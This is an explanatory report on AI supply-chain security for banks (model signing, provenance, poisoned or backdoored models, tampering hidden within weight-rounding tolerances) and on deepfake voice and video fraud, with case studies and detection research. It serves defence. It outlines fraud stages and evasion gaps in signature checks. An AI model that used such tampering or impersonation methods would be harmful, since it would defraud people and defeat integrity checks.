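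OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a prototype on Kaggle, Google's model hub, that automatically signs each model under the uploader's account. Only authorised users can sign for an organisation, so a stranger could not sign as OpenAI. But the hub would also mark a model from a lookalike account as signed, and a hurried user may not notice one missing letter in the name. OpenSSF is therefore too optimistic in concluding that users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from a spoofed account. A bank is safe from lookalike accounts only if its software checks the signer against a list of the exact accounts it trusts.

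The Coalition for Secure AI warns that someone inside a company could alter a model between training and publication. It recommends signing the model at the end of training and again at publication. If the hashes differ and no record explains the change, someone has tampered with the model. This works only if the insider cannot also make the first signature, and it does not detect tampering during training. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite a 2024 example of such tampering, in which the Chinese technology company ByteDance reportedly fired an intern for interfering with a training process.

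Even when training data is poisoned, everything the developer signs can be true and every hash in the dataset manifest can match. The records become useful once someone identifies the poisoned data, because they show which models the developer trained on it.

Fine-tuning a model produces new weights and a new signature, neither of which shows whether the parent model had a backdoor. If an attestation gives the parent's hash, the bank can check within minutes whether a newly reported backdoor affects that parent. Without an attestation, researchers may still be able to identify the parent. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes methods that have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone. Even if the parent had a backdoor, it may not have survived fine-tuning, so the bank would still have to test the fine-tuned model's behaviour.

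### Whether anyone can prove which data produced a model

An attestation that a particular dataset produced a model's weights is a claim by the developer. The obvious way to check it is to train the model again. This may be practical for a bank's own fraud model, because such models are small and the bank already has the data. For a model like Olmo 3, retraining would take weeks and cost millions of dollars.

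Even then, the new weights would probably not match exactly. Liu and Tsai found that quantising a finished model with different compiler settings produces different files, and quantising is far simpler than training. In training, each adjustment builds on the last, so small rounding differences can grow.

The verifier could accept a close match, but an attacker could then hide changes within the tolerance. Liu and Tsai measured this for quantised files. Random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could pass as ordinary rounding differences, and their statistical test missed a deliberate edit to one part of the model. The tolerance for a whole training run would presumably have to be larger than for quantisation.

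Meiklejohn and colleagues describe a check that takes less computation, proposed by Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud in 2023. The developer gives a verifier a transcript of the training, which is meant to show that a particular procedure and dataset produced the weights. The verifier also needs the entire dataset. Many developers would refuse to hand it over, though a regulator might be able to require it.

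Zero-knowledge proofs avoid this problem by letting a developer prove that a calculation was correct without revealing the data used. Several teams have built such proofs for simple statistical models, and at least two have for neural networks. But the proofs are either very large or very slow to produce, and in 2025 Meiklejohn and colleagues knew of no system that was practical for large models. In August 2026, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* still discussed provable training records as a research problem, not as something a bank could request from a supplier.

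A developer could also train the model inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a processor that can sign a statement about which program it ran on which inputs. Users would then have to trust the hardware maker instead of the developer. Meiklejohn and colleagues suggest using such an environment to compute the dataset commitment during training, but leave the design to future work.

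Even a perfect proof of training would establish only a model's provenance. If the dataset contained 250 poisoned documents, the proof would correctly show that the developer had trained on them, but not that they were poisoned.

### Who signs models, and who checks

Several large publishers now sign their models. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in the NGC Catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all the company's Command models on Hugging Face. Hugging Face has long let developers sign uploads with keys they manage themselves, but studies from 2023 and 2024 found that fewer than 2% of models used this option. PyPI dropped a similar option for Python packages in 2023, after few developers had used it and many of the signatures could not be verified. Automatic signing by the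 hub, as in the Kaggle prototype, removes most of the work that put developers off.

Signatures are of little use if nobody checks them, and the earlier study of public code found no sign that developers routinely check where models come from. Part of the reason is that common software does not do it for them. *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (Kliukovkin, 2026) examines KServe, a widely used system for running models on servers. In its usual setup, whenever KServe starts another copy of a model, it downloads the model from an address whose contents can change and checks nothing. Operators who want to verify a signature have to set that up themselves.

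Kliukovkin has proposed that KServe support two checks. In the first, KServe accepts only a model whose hash matches the one the operator specified. This prevents anyone, including the developer, from replacing the model unnoticed, but the operator has to update the hash for every new version. In the second, KServe accepts any model signed by an approved signer. This makes updates easier, but KServe would accept a malicious version signed by someone who had stolen the developer's login. The proposal was still under review in July 2026.

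Verifying a model's files need not slow delivery much. In Kliukovkin's tests, hashing the files while they downloaded added less than 0.1% to delivery time, whereas hashing them afterwards added up to 53%. With either method, someone with access to the server could alter the files after the check, so the Coalition for Secure AI recommends checking them after download and again immediately before loading.

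### What governments recommend and require

Official advice now favours these records, but most of it is voluntary. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends checksums and signatures for data and models. It also recommends reproducible builds, in which the developer supplies the components and instructions so that users can build the model themselves and compare the result. For a large language model, the cost of retraining is an obstacle.

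Cyber security agencies in all seven G7 countries support the group's guidance on AI bills of materials, which explicitly creates no legal requirements. In July 2026, American agencies and partners in many other countries updated their general advice on software inventories in CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026).

Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's summary, contrasts the voluntary G7 guidance with parallel duties in the EU's AI Act, which are binding once they take effect. It suggests that a bill of materials could help companies meet some of those duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, also requires banks to manage the risks of the technology services they buy. A valid model signature would not be enough to meet this general duty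 concerning suppliers.

If no law requires a signature or a bill of materials, a bank that buys a model can ask for one in the contract. The Australian Signals Directorate advises writing security requirements into contracts in general. A free download usually has no supplier to negotiate with, so the bank can only choose a developer who already publishes these records or do without them.

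## How deepfake impersonation is used to steal payments

A fraudster who imitates a bank's finance director targets an employee who can send money. Model signatures and provenance records don't help, because the fraudster does not have to touch the bank's models or data. Posing as an executive or supplier to obtain a payment is usually called business email compromise. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report*, which compiles complaints about internet crime, also includes phone numbers and virtual meetings in its definition. Deepfakes make those calls and meetings more convincing.

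### What voice and face software takes in and produces

Software can imitate a voice in two ways. A text-to-speech system uses a recording of the target to turn typed text into speech in the target's voice. A voice-conversion system also uses a recording of the target, but it changes the fraudster's own speech into the target's voice. It can do this during a call, so the fraudster can answer questions.

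Neither system needs much of the target's speech, because it has already learned how speech works from recordings of other people. In 2023, Microsoft researchers published VALL-E, a text-to-speech system trained on about 60,000 hours of English. It represents sound as tokens and predicts which ones come next, much as a language model does with text. Given a sentence and a three-second recording of a new speaker, it produces the sentence in a similar voice.

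The researchers tested VALL-E on clear recordings of people reading aloud, so their result does not mean that any three-second clip will deceive a colleague over the phone. ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do* repeats the security company McAfee's claim that three seconds is enough for an "85% match", but a match score does not measure how often listeners believe the voice. But most executives have far more than three seconds of speech online, and fraudsters can hide flaws in a clone with background noise or a line that seems to cut out.

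Live face replacement starts with webcam video of the fraudster and at least one photograph of the person being impersonated. For each frame, the software finds the fraudster's face, works out its expression and angle, generates the impersonated person's face to match, and blends it into the frame. The meeting software receives the result as if it came from an ordinary webcam. SimSwap, a research system from 2020, could put a person's face into a video using a single photograph.

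A fraudster can also prepare a video in advance. Lip-syncing software alters existing footage of the person being impersonated so that their mouth movements match new audio.

| Technique | What goes in | What comes out | Can the fraudster respond live? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-to-speech cloning | Recording of the target, typed text | Speech in the target's voice | Only as fast as someone can type |
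| Voice conversion | Recording of the target, fraudster's speech | Fraudster's words in the target's voice | Yes |
| Lip-syncing | Video of the target, new audio | Altered video of the target | No, if prepared in advance |
| Live face replacement | Picture of the target, fraudster's webcam video | Fraudster's movements with the target's face | Yes |

### The stages of the fraud

Suppose a group of fraudsters wants money from the bank in the earlier examples. They would typically proceed as follows:

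1. They look for an employee who can send large payments, for example by searching job titles online.
2. They write to the employee in an executive's name about a secret and urgent deal. A company takeover is a good pretext because real takeovers are confidential. The employee does not expect to have heard of it, and has a reason not to mention it to colleagues.
3. The supposed executive calls and repeats the request in a cloned voice, perhaps with a cloned face.
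4. A second impostor, often posing as a lawyer, confirms the deal and explains where to send the money.
5. The employee makes the payment, sometimes as several transfers.
6. Accomplices move the money through accounts in different countries and convert it into cryptocurrency.

The employee usually gets the lawyer's name and contact details from the first impostor, so the second impostor's confirmation comes from the same group, even though it seems independent.

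Fraudsters need deepfakes only for the calls, and they can succeed without any calls. JNS's *Fake CEO Scammers Indicted in Israel* describes a case with no cloned voices or faces, in which four people are accused of taking about $10 million from five European companies. According to prosecutors, they used fake email accounts and forged documents to persuade employees to pay a new "clearing firm", whose accounts belonged to the defendants.

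### The pre-recorded meeting at Arup

In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received an email in the name of the chief financial officer at head office, inviting them to a video meeting about confidential transactions. The Standard's *200m lost following CFOs order in meeting* reports that four to six other people were due to attend. Police quoted by TRT World said all of them were impersonations.

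The employee made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts, totalling about HK$200 million ($25 million). The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million* reports that this took less than a week. The employee discovered the fraud days later when contacting headquarters, according to China Daily (2024).

The police concluded that the fraudsters had recorded the meeting in advance. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written reply to a legislator in June 2024, explains that the fraudsters made the recording using public video clips and recordings of the executive's voice. The employee and the fraudsters did not interact during the meeting. The fake chief financial officer gave instructions, ended the meeting on a pretext, and sent further payment instructions by instant message.

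Many retellings leave out that the video was prepared in advance, so a direct question to the chief financial officer would have gone unanswered. The World Economic Forum (2025), for example, describes the employee as talking to deepfakes. The case shows that a prepared video can be enough when a senior person does all the talking and junior staff are not expected to interrupt. It is not evidence that criminals in early 2024 could run a live meeting with several convincing false faces.

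The Standard reports that the fraudsters also contacted staff in Hong Kong by WhatsApp, email and one-to-one video meetings, and told other employees to attend the group meeting. It is unclear whether any of the one-to-one meetings were live.

The fraudsters carried out much of this fraud by email and chat, including the invitation and the later instructions. Only the video could show several familiar colleagues apparently taking part in the deal, and this probably helped the fraudsters obtain such a large sum. The loss was more than ten times the average in the Israeli email case, though the comparison is only suggestive because the companies were different. Arup's chief information officer, quoted in the World Economic Forum's *This engineering firm was hit by a deepfake fraud*, said that no systems were compromised and called the attack "technology-enhanced social engineering".

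Fraudsters used nearly the same method again that May. An employee of a multinational trading company in Hong Kong received a WhatsApp message from someone posing as a chief financial officer in Britain, then joined a video meeting that lasted almost 30 minutes. The police believe the fraudsters played altered public footage. The employee sent nearly HK$4 million.

### A cloned lawyer at Fideuram

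Fideuram is the private banking arm of Intesa Sanpaolo, Italy's largest bank. The main English account of the fraud against Fideuram is Reuters' *AI messaging scam costs Italy's top bank Intesa millions, sources say* (2026), which relies on two unnamed sources. Both banks declined to comment.

In February 2026, Fideuram's chairman received a WhatsApp message that seemed to come from Intesa's chief executive and asked for urgent help with an overseas transaction. A caller who sounded like a senior partner at a prominent law firm then confirmed the request. According to the sources, the fraudsters had cloned the lawyer's voice with AI. The chairman told the finance department to arrange the transfers, and Fideuram sent €95 million ($108 million), mainly to China and Hong Kong.

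According to L'Unione Sarda's *Truffa a Fideuram con un falso WhatsApp e una voce modificata*, the message gave practical reasons why Intesa could not make the payments itself. Gli Stati Generali's *Il falso WhatsApp di Messina, la voce clonata con l'AI* reports that the account details came in emails that imitated the law firm's. Both articles draw on the Italian newspaper Corriere della Sera.

Fideuram quickly noticed irregularities and alerted banks and authorities abroad. Reuters' sources say that about €53 million was recovered and about €36 million is still missing, which leaves roughly €6 million unexplained. Gli Stati Generali puts the recovered amount at €59 million, which would close the gap, but the two sums it lists, €40 million from a Chinese bank and €13 million found in Portugal, add up to €53 million. L'Unione Sarda reports that China blocked "more than" €40 million, so rounding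 may explain part of the difference. Much of the missing money passed through a Portuguese bank and into bitcoin. Milan prosecutors have one suspect, whose name may be false.

The cloned voice probably mattered more here than it would have if the caller had posed as someone the chairman had never met. Fideuram's chairman knew this lawyer, so the wrong voice could have ended the fraud. The opening message and the emails were older techniques that needed no AI. The published accounts don't show whether they would have been enough on their own, and Reuters gives no technical evidence that the voice was a clone.

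The finance department received its instructions from the real chairman, whom the fraudsters had deceived. Checking the caller's identity would not have helped, because the chairman believed the instructions were genuine and would have confirmed them if anyone had called back. Other employees had little reason to doubt a request from someone with that much authority.

In 2025, fraudsters used a cloned voice to imitate a government minister and persuaded the wealthy Italian businessman Massimo Moratti to send nearly €1 million abroad. The money was later recovered.

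### The $129 million indictment

On November 5, 2026, federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment alleging a much larger series of frauds. It accuses three men of working with others to target thousands of businesses between July 2024 and February 2026 and steal about $129 million. All three are presumed innocent, and lawyers for one of them deny that he was involved.

Biometric Update's *Deepfake CEOs, stolen lawyer identities fuel alleged $129M fraud* describes the alleged method. The group picked accounting staff who could approve large transfers. Posing as their chief executive, it used an electronic signature service such as DocuSign to ask them to sign a nondisclosure agreement about a confidential deal. This made the request look like ordinary business and seemed to put the employee under a legal duty to keep quiet. The group then called the employee using a clone of the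 chief executive's voice, and sometimes of their face as well. The supposed executive then referred the employee to a lawyer.

The group usually used the names of real lawyers in the European offices of large international firms. An employee who looked up the name would have found a genuine lawyer, but no proof that the lawyer was the caller. One defendant allegedly had a handwritten script titled "Lawyer Call", with language to discourage employees from discussing the deal with colleagues.

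Press reports of the indictment list six thefts. The exact amounts in The Pulse of NH's *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs, defrauding companies* add up to $31.9 million. The largest theft took $11.6 million from a British financial technology company. The others took $2.7 million to $5.2 million each from two hospital systems, a bank, a mutual fund company and a pet food company. If the remaining thefts were similar in size, about two dozen in total would account for the full $129 million, so perhaps 1% or less of the thousands of targets would have paid. The true number could be higher, because prosecutors may have chosen the largest thefts as examples.

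An attempt could fail even if the employee was deceived. In October 2024, an employee of a New York investment bank authorised a payment of about $2.85 million, but the bank's back office stopped it.

The Pulse of NH and the Associated Press' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* describe the group using AI to impersonate both executives and lawyers, while Biometric Update mentions AI only for the executives and describes the lawyers' identities as stolen. If the employees had never heard the lawyers speak, cloning the lawyers' voices would have added little, because a person with a script could play that part, as in older frauds.

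Cloning the chief executives' voices would have been more useful, because employees might recognise them. It would also have let a small group imitate the heads of many companies without finding a mimic for each one. If the allegations are correct, AI may therefore have increased the number of companies the group could attack more than its chance of success with any one of them. The indictment does not identify the software, and there is no similar group that worked without AI to compare this one with.

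According to Information Age's *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million*, the money went through accounts in countries including the United States, Spain, Greece, Singapore and China before the group converted it into cryptocurrency. One defendant allegedly boasted of laundering more than $400 million in three years. That is over three times the alleged proceeds of this scheme, so if the boast was true, most of the laundered money came from other sources.

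### What the FBI's figures count

The FBI received 22,364 complaints in 2025 that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million. PYMNTS's *FBI Flags $893 Million in AI-Driven Scams* notes that the FBI had never reported such complaints separately before, so there is no earlier year to compare. About 71% of the losses came from investment scams, in which criminals use AI for things like fake celebrity endorsements and large numbers of personalised conversations. Business email compromise accounted for far less:

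| Business email compromise in 2025 | All complaints | Complaints that mention AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% |
| Losses | $3.05 billion | $30.3 million | 1.0% |

The true share is probably higher. The FBI labels a complaint as AI-related only if the information reported refers to AI, so the count misses cases where victims don't know AI was used or don't think to mention it. A victim cannot tell whether a chatbot wrote a fluent email, and may not know whether a fake voice was cloned with AI or imitated by a person.

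IBTimes UK's *Three Men Indicted Over Alleged $129 Million AI Fraud Using Fake CEOs* dates three of the alleged thefts in the New York indictment to between March and June 2025. They total $21.5 million, more than two thirds of the FBI's AI-related total for business email compromise in the whole year. The two American thefts alone come to almost a third of the FBI's total. One group could have been responsible for that much, but the FBI's count more likely misses many cases. Some victims, especially those abroad, may also never have complained to the FBI.

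The FBI's breakdown of AI-related losses by type of crime is also incomplete. It adds up to $799 million, about $95 million less than the total, and the FBI does not explain the difference. Even if the missing $95 million all came from business email compromise, only about 4% of losses from that crime would be AI-related.

The figure could also be too high as a measure of deepfakes, because it includes cases in which AI only wrote the emails.

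Underreporting would have to be extreme to close the gap. If victims mentioned AI in cases covering only a tenth of the losses it was involved in, AI-related losses would be about $300 million, still only 10% of the total. For AI to be involved in half of all losses, victims would have to leave it out of complaints covering 98% of the AI-related losses. That is conceivable for AI-written emails but less likely for cloned voices, since the victim usually finds out that the real executive never made the call, and an AI clone is then an obvious explanation. A bank that prepared only for deepfakes would therefore remain exposed to most of this fraud.

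Reported business email compromise did not rise suddenly as voice cloning became cheap and widely available. In 2022, the FBI counted 21,832 cases with losses of about $2.7 billion, according to the consulting company Deloitte. By 2025, both numbers had risen by only about 13%, while reported losses from all internet crime had roughly doubled. Better controls at companies may have hidden some of the effect of deepfakes.

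Police figures from Hong Kong also suggest that successful deepfake frauds are rare but can be very large. The police began counting deepfake cases separately in 2023 and had received three by the end of May 2024. Two were the video meetings described above. In the third, a group used face-swapping software to apply for loans in a scheme involving HK$200,000. The legislator who requested the figures had cited a study that found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the first quarter of 2024, but the police received only one case that quarter. The government later reported three cases for January to November 2024. By comparison, *LCQ9*, a government reply to another legislator in October 2025, cites 20,760 deception cases of all kinds in the first half of that year.

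### The $40 billion forecast

Deloitte predicted that generative AI "could enable" fraud losses to grow from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027, or by 32% a year, according to Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* (2024). The forecast is widely repeated, sometimes in shortened form. The University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*, for example, refers to a projected $40 billion loss "due to AI fraud".

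The shorter version is misleading because the forecast seems to start from all reported losses, not from an estimate of losses that AI caused. The FBI's total for losses from all internet crime in 2023, with or without AI, was $12.5 billion. A Deloitte principal quoted by Equipment Finance News used the same number for American fraud losses that year and applied the 32% growth rate to it. The forecast therefore seems to be based on the assumption that AI will make total losses grow quickly.

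As a forecast of total losses, it has done well so far:

| Year | $12.3 billion growing by 32% a year | Total losses reported to the FBI | Losses in complaints that mention AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $12.3 billion | $12.5 billion | Not reported |
| 2024 | $16.2 billion | $16.6 billion | Not reported |
| 2025 | $21.4 billion | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| 2027 | $37.3 billion | – | – |

Growth of exactly 32% a year would bring the total to about $37 billion in 2027, so the published $40 billion implies slightly faster growth. Reported losses would have to rise by about 38% a year for two years to reach $40 billion from the 2025 total, which would be fast but not unprecedented. AI-related losses alone would have to grow 45-fold to reach $40 billion by 2027.

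Even if total losses reach $40 billion, this would not show that AI was the cause. Losses reported to the FBI had already grown from $4.2 billion in 2020 to $10.3 billion in 2022, before most people had access to generative AI. The forecast needs an estimate of how much losses would have grown without AI, which cannot be calculated from a growth rate for all fraud.

Deloitte also estimated that email fraud using generative AI could cost about $11.5 billion by 2027 in what it called an "aggressive" scenario. That is nearly four times the losses from all business email compromise in 2025, with or without AI. A later Deloitte forecast covers authorised push payment fraud, in which the victim is tricked into sending the money. In its baseline, American losses rise from $8.3 billion in 2024 to $14.9 billion in 2028, or about 16% a year, half the rate in the better-known forecast. The later forecast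 is based on reports to the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer protection agency, and includes many kinds of scam, so it does not estimate companies' losses to deepfakes either.

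## Whether people and software can recognise a fake voice or face

The frauds described above succeeded because employees believed what they heard or saw. A bank might hope that alert staff or detection software would notice the fake. People often run together three separate things that such a check might establish: whether AI made a voice or face, whether it belongs to the person the caller claims to be, and whether it is live. The answers can differ in almost any combination:

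| What reaches the clerk | Made by AI? | The claimed person? | Live, not recorded? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finance director calls | No | Yes | Yes |
| A mimic imitates the director | No | No | Yes |
| A fraudster plays a recording of the director | No | Yes | No |
| A fraudster speaks through voice-conversion software | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fraudsters play a deepfake video they prepared earlier | Yes | No | No |
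| A director who can no longer speak uses a clone of their own voice | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Software that recognised AI-generated speech perfectly would still miss a human mimic or a recording of a real voice, because AI made neither. It would also flag a genuine director who speaks through a clone of their own voice. Such cases are unusual, but *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) mentions speech devices that use cloned voices for people who have lost the ability to speak.

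### Recognising AI-generated faces

Most people are poor at recognising AI-generated faces, but they can improve quickly. *Training humans to detect AI-generated faces* (Dawel, George and colleagues, 2026), published in the journal PNAS in June, tested 45 adults before and after about an hour of training. In one test, participants tried to pick out an AI-generated face shown with two real ones. Guessing would be right 33% of the time. The Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet reports that participants were right 41% of the time before training and 81% afterwards. Assuming they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the fake, they recognised about 12% of the fakes before training and 72% after.

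During the training, participants rated about 100 faces, half of them AI-generated, for symmetry, proportion, attractiveness, distinctiveness, memorability and expressiveness, and learned which ones were fake. They were not taught to look for flaws such as mismatched earrings. Dawel, Mah and colleagues explain in *People can learn to spot AI faces* that AI faces tend to be more symmetrical and attractive than real ones, while most people expect a fake to look odd. The tests used new faces, so participants could not answer from memory. A control study ruled out practice at the test as the explanation, and a Canadian laboratory that repeated the training got an equally strong result.

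This was a surprise because ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* had concluded in February that the skill was not easy to train. It described an earlier study in which even people with exceptional face-recognition skills had only a modest advantage. It is less clear how long the benefit of training lasts, but the University of Southampton's *Researchers help people detect AI faces* (2026) reports that a different short training programme was still effective after 20 days.

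The PNAS result may not carry over to a video call. All the AI faces were still pictures from one generator, StyleGAN3, and all the participants were young adults. They also knew that exactly one of the three faces was fake and could compare it with two real ones, which an employee on a call usually can't do.

Fake videos of faces are harder to recognise when they are made with newer software. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) showed silent five-second videos of people speaking to an estimated 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities. Half the videos were real, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The volunteers recognised 76.0% of the real videos but only 52.6% of the fakes made with seven recent generators, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% of the fakes from two older collections.

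One of the generators, LTX 2.3, made each clip by animating the first frame of a real video. Volunteers called 25.2% of these clips fake and wrongly called 24.0% of real clips fake, so they apparently could not tell the two apart. The new videos were entirely AI-generated, whereas a fraudster on a live call would more likely replace only the face. The older collections included some face replacement, and volunteers caught 19 of 38 clips made with SimSwap, the 2020 system described earlier. People might do better with sound and more time.

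### Recognising cloned voices

Listeners can be fairly good at noticing that a voice sounds artificial and still mistake a clone for the person it imitates. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested both abilities with voice clones of 220 people, made by the commercial service ElevenLabs. In the matching test, 304 listeners, who had not been told that some clips were AI-generated, heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both. They accepted a clone as the real speaker about 80% of the time. When the clips came from two different people with similar voices, the typical listener judged them to be the same person in only 11% of trials.

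In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) ran a larger matching test with 1,290 listeners and the voices of 100 celebrities. Listeners accepted a clone as the real speaker 59% of the time. This is well below the earlier 80%, but they matched two real recordings of the same person only 69% of the time, so a clone was just ten percentage points less convincing than the speaker's own voice. Both figures were probably lower because the real recordings came from different interviews and podcasts, and a person's voice varies between occasions.

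Other experiments asked listeners directly whether a voice was real or AI-generated. Barrington and colleagues gave this task to another 300 people, and Lavan and colleagues gave it to 50 people using clones of 40 speakers. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments through an online game with voices from 138 systems. In all three, guessing would be right half the time:

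| Study | Listeners | AI voices recognised | Real voices recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | 300 | 61% | 67% |
| Lavan and colleagues | 50 | 42% | 62% |
| Müller and Choong | 1,768 | 71% | 64% |

In Lavan and colleagues' experiment, listeners called cloned voices human nearly as often as real ones, and the small difference could be due to chance. Müller and Choong's higher figure partly reflects older and less convincing systems. For voices from commercial services, which a fraudster could easily use, their players' accuracy was 61.3%. Müller works for Resemble AI, which makes such voices.

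Müller and Choong repeated a 2021 game in which players recognised 72.9% of fake voices and 72.7% of real ones. In the repeat, players recognised fakes about as well as before but wrongly called more than a third of real voices fake. The researchers conclude that people have become more suspicious without getting better at detection. Some of the real clips came from collections published after 2021, so the different recordings may explain part of the drop in accuracy on real voices. If bank staff had become this suspicious, they would doubt many genuine colleagues and customers.

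Training seems to help less with voices than with faces. The game revealed the right answer after every clip, yet accuracy rose only from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after 15 rounds. Some of that gain may have come from weaker players giving up. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) describes another large experiment in which hearing examples of deepfakes beforehand made only a slight difference.

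Listeners may judge the same real voice differently depending on which other voices they hear with it. Lavan and colleagues used the same 40 real recordings in two experiments. Listeners called them human 81% of the time when the other voices were fairly obvious fakes, but 62% when the others were good clones. People's expectations therefore affect their answers, which makes it hard to apply laboratory results to an office. Participants in most of these experiments knew they were looking for fakes, and often about half the clips were fake. A payments clerk may never have received a deepfake call, and the caller may be pressing them to hurry.

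*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to a real fraud by using the openings of invented scam calls, though the AI voices did not imitate anyone in particular. The 22 participants judged 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The human speakers were reading a script that included every "uh" and "um", which may have made them sound artificial. With so few participants and clips, the result is weak evidence that people generally do worse than chance.

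Staff have some advantages over laboratory listeners because they can ask questions and may know the real person well. Earlier research cited by Tang and Groh found that listeners match familiar voices more accurately than unfamiliar ones. None of these experiments tested clones of the listeners' own colleagues or asked finance staff to decide on a payment. Unsuspecting staff would probably notice a clone less often than laboratory listeners do, but nobody knows how much less often.

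### What detection software looks for

Developers train detectors on examples of real and fake media, much as a bank trains a fraud model on past payments. The detector learns whatever differences separate the two groups, including ones that people cannot hear or see.

Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026), in *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, examined 36 measurable features of speech. The most useful described the lowest resonance of the throat and mouth, which changes as a speaker opens and closes the mouth. This resonance averaged 666 hertz in real speech and 553 hertz in the fakes, and varied less in the fakes. But the gap depended heavily on the software that made the fakes. Output from one of the six systems in the training data averaged 660 hertz, so this feature would hardly distinguish it from a real voice.

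Image detectors look for traces of how software made the picture. Many generators enlarge a coarse image into a detailed one, which can leave faint regular patterns. Face replacement can leave seams where the new face meets the original picture. Some video detectors also look for unnatural changes between frames. Different kinds of generator leave different traces, so a detector that has learned to recognise one kind can miss another (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026, *VendorBench-100*).

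Phone lines remove some of this evidence. Many measure the sound 8,000 times per second, which cannot capture frequencies above 4,000 hertz, and earlier research found the most useful traces of fake speech at high frequencies. Compression also removes detail that listeners would hardly miss.

Sukhdeve and colleagues measured the effect as an equal error rate, which is the error rate when a detector's threshold is set so that it misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags real clips. Guessing gives 50%. A detector using all 36 features had a rate of 9.5% on clean audio and 23.5% on audio that had mostly gone through phone or internet coding. The second test also included 13 types of fake that were not in the training data, so coding explains only part of the rise. A detector using only the four resonance features had a smaller rise, from 17.0% to 22.9%, but was hardly better on the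 second test. Both detectors were simple and trained on 2019 data, and the researchers built them to study the features rather than to compete with the best systems.

Live calls add another difficulty, because a bank would need to know whether the voice is fake before the clerk makes the payment. According to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026), most detectors analyse a complete recording, and researchers have done little work on audio that is still arriving.

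### How detectors perform outside the laboratory

Detectors can be far less accurate on fakes from new generators than on the fakes they learned from. Shykula and colleagues tested nine recent video detectors, all trained on a dataset from 2019. They measured each detector's AUROC, which is how often it would rate a random fake as more suspicious than a random real video. Guessing would score 50%. The nine scored between 76% and 94% on an older type of fake, but between 44% and 70% on videos from new generators. One detector scored only 13.6% on one new generator, so it usually rated the real videos as more suspicious than the fakes.

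Old training data caused much of this failure. When the researchers retrained the best detector on videos from one newer generator, its average score rose from 76.0% to 82.3%, and it scored at least 93% on three commercial generators it had not been trained on. Retraining on a second generator made almost no difference, and retraining on a third lowered the average. Detector suppliers therefore have to keep collecting new fakes without knowing in advance which ones will help.

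The *DF26* videos came from researchers, not criminals, whereas *ML-ITW* (Li, Xue and colleagues, 2026) collected real and fake speech by 180 public figures from seven social media platforms, in 14 languages. It tested 11 audio detectors, nine of which had equal error rates below 8% on a laboratory test from 2019. On the social media clips, all 11 had rates between 40% and 50%, little better than guessing. One detector's rate rose from 0.15% to 49.4%. Training the same design on a different dataset brought its rate down to 27.65%, the best result. The researchers labelled some clips as fake because the words did not fit the speaker's known views. They dropped doubtful cases, but a few of the "fakes" could still be human impressions, which an AI detector would be right not to flag.

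Commercial detectors have done better than free ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (2025) tested detectors on media that people had encountered on social media or submitted to a detection service during 2024. The best commercial detectors classified 89% of audio, 82% of images and 78% of videos correctly. These were versions from December 2024, so current products may do better or worse against current fakes. The audio result may also be too high, because the people labelling the recordings had used commercial detectors as an aid. Audio detectors retrained for the study were much more likely to miss a fake when the recording had background music.

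Detectors do much better in some audio tests. *DetectZoo* (2026) reports an equal error rate of 1.20% for the best detector on In-the-Wild, an older collection of English deepfakes found online. The detector that ran alongside Müller and Choong's listening game was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players, although its accuracy fell to about 84% on two of the newer types of voice. It was trained partly on internal data that outsiders cannot examine.

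Error rates range from about 1% to 50%, so a supplier's accuracy figure means little unless the bank knows which fakes and recordings the product was tested on. The bank would learn more by testing the product on its own phone recordings and on clones from current software. It should also test the cut-off it plans to use. Deshmukh and colleagues compared 36 image detectors and found that some ranked images well from least to most suspicious but classified them poorly at the default cut-off.

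### Voice recognition and liveness checks at banks

Some banks let customers identify themselves by voice. When a customer enrols, software turns a recording into a voiceprint, a list of numbers that describes the voice. On a later call, the software makes a new voiceprint and measures how similar the two are, often with the formula

similarity = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a and b are the two voiceprints, a · b is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, and ‖a‖ and ‖b‖ are their lengths. The similarity is 1 if the voiceprints point in exactly the same direction. The bank accepts the caller if the similarity is above a chosen cut-off. Raising the cut-off keeps out more impostors but also turns away more genuine customers who have a cold or a bad line.

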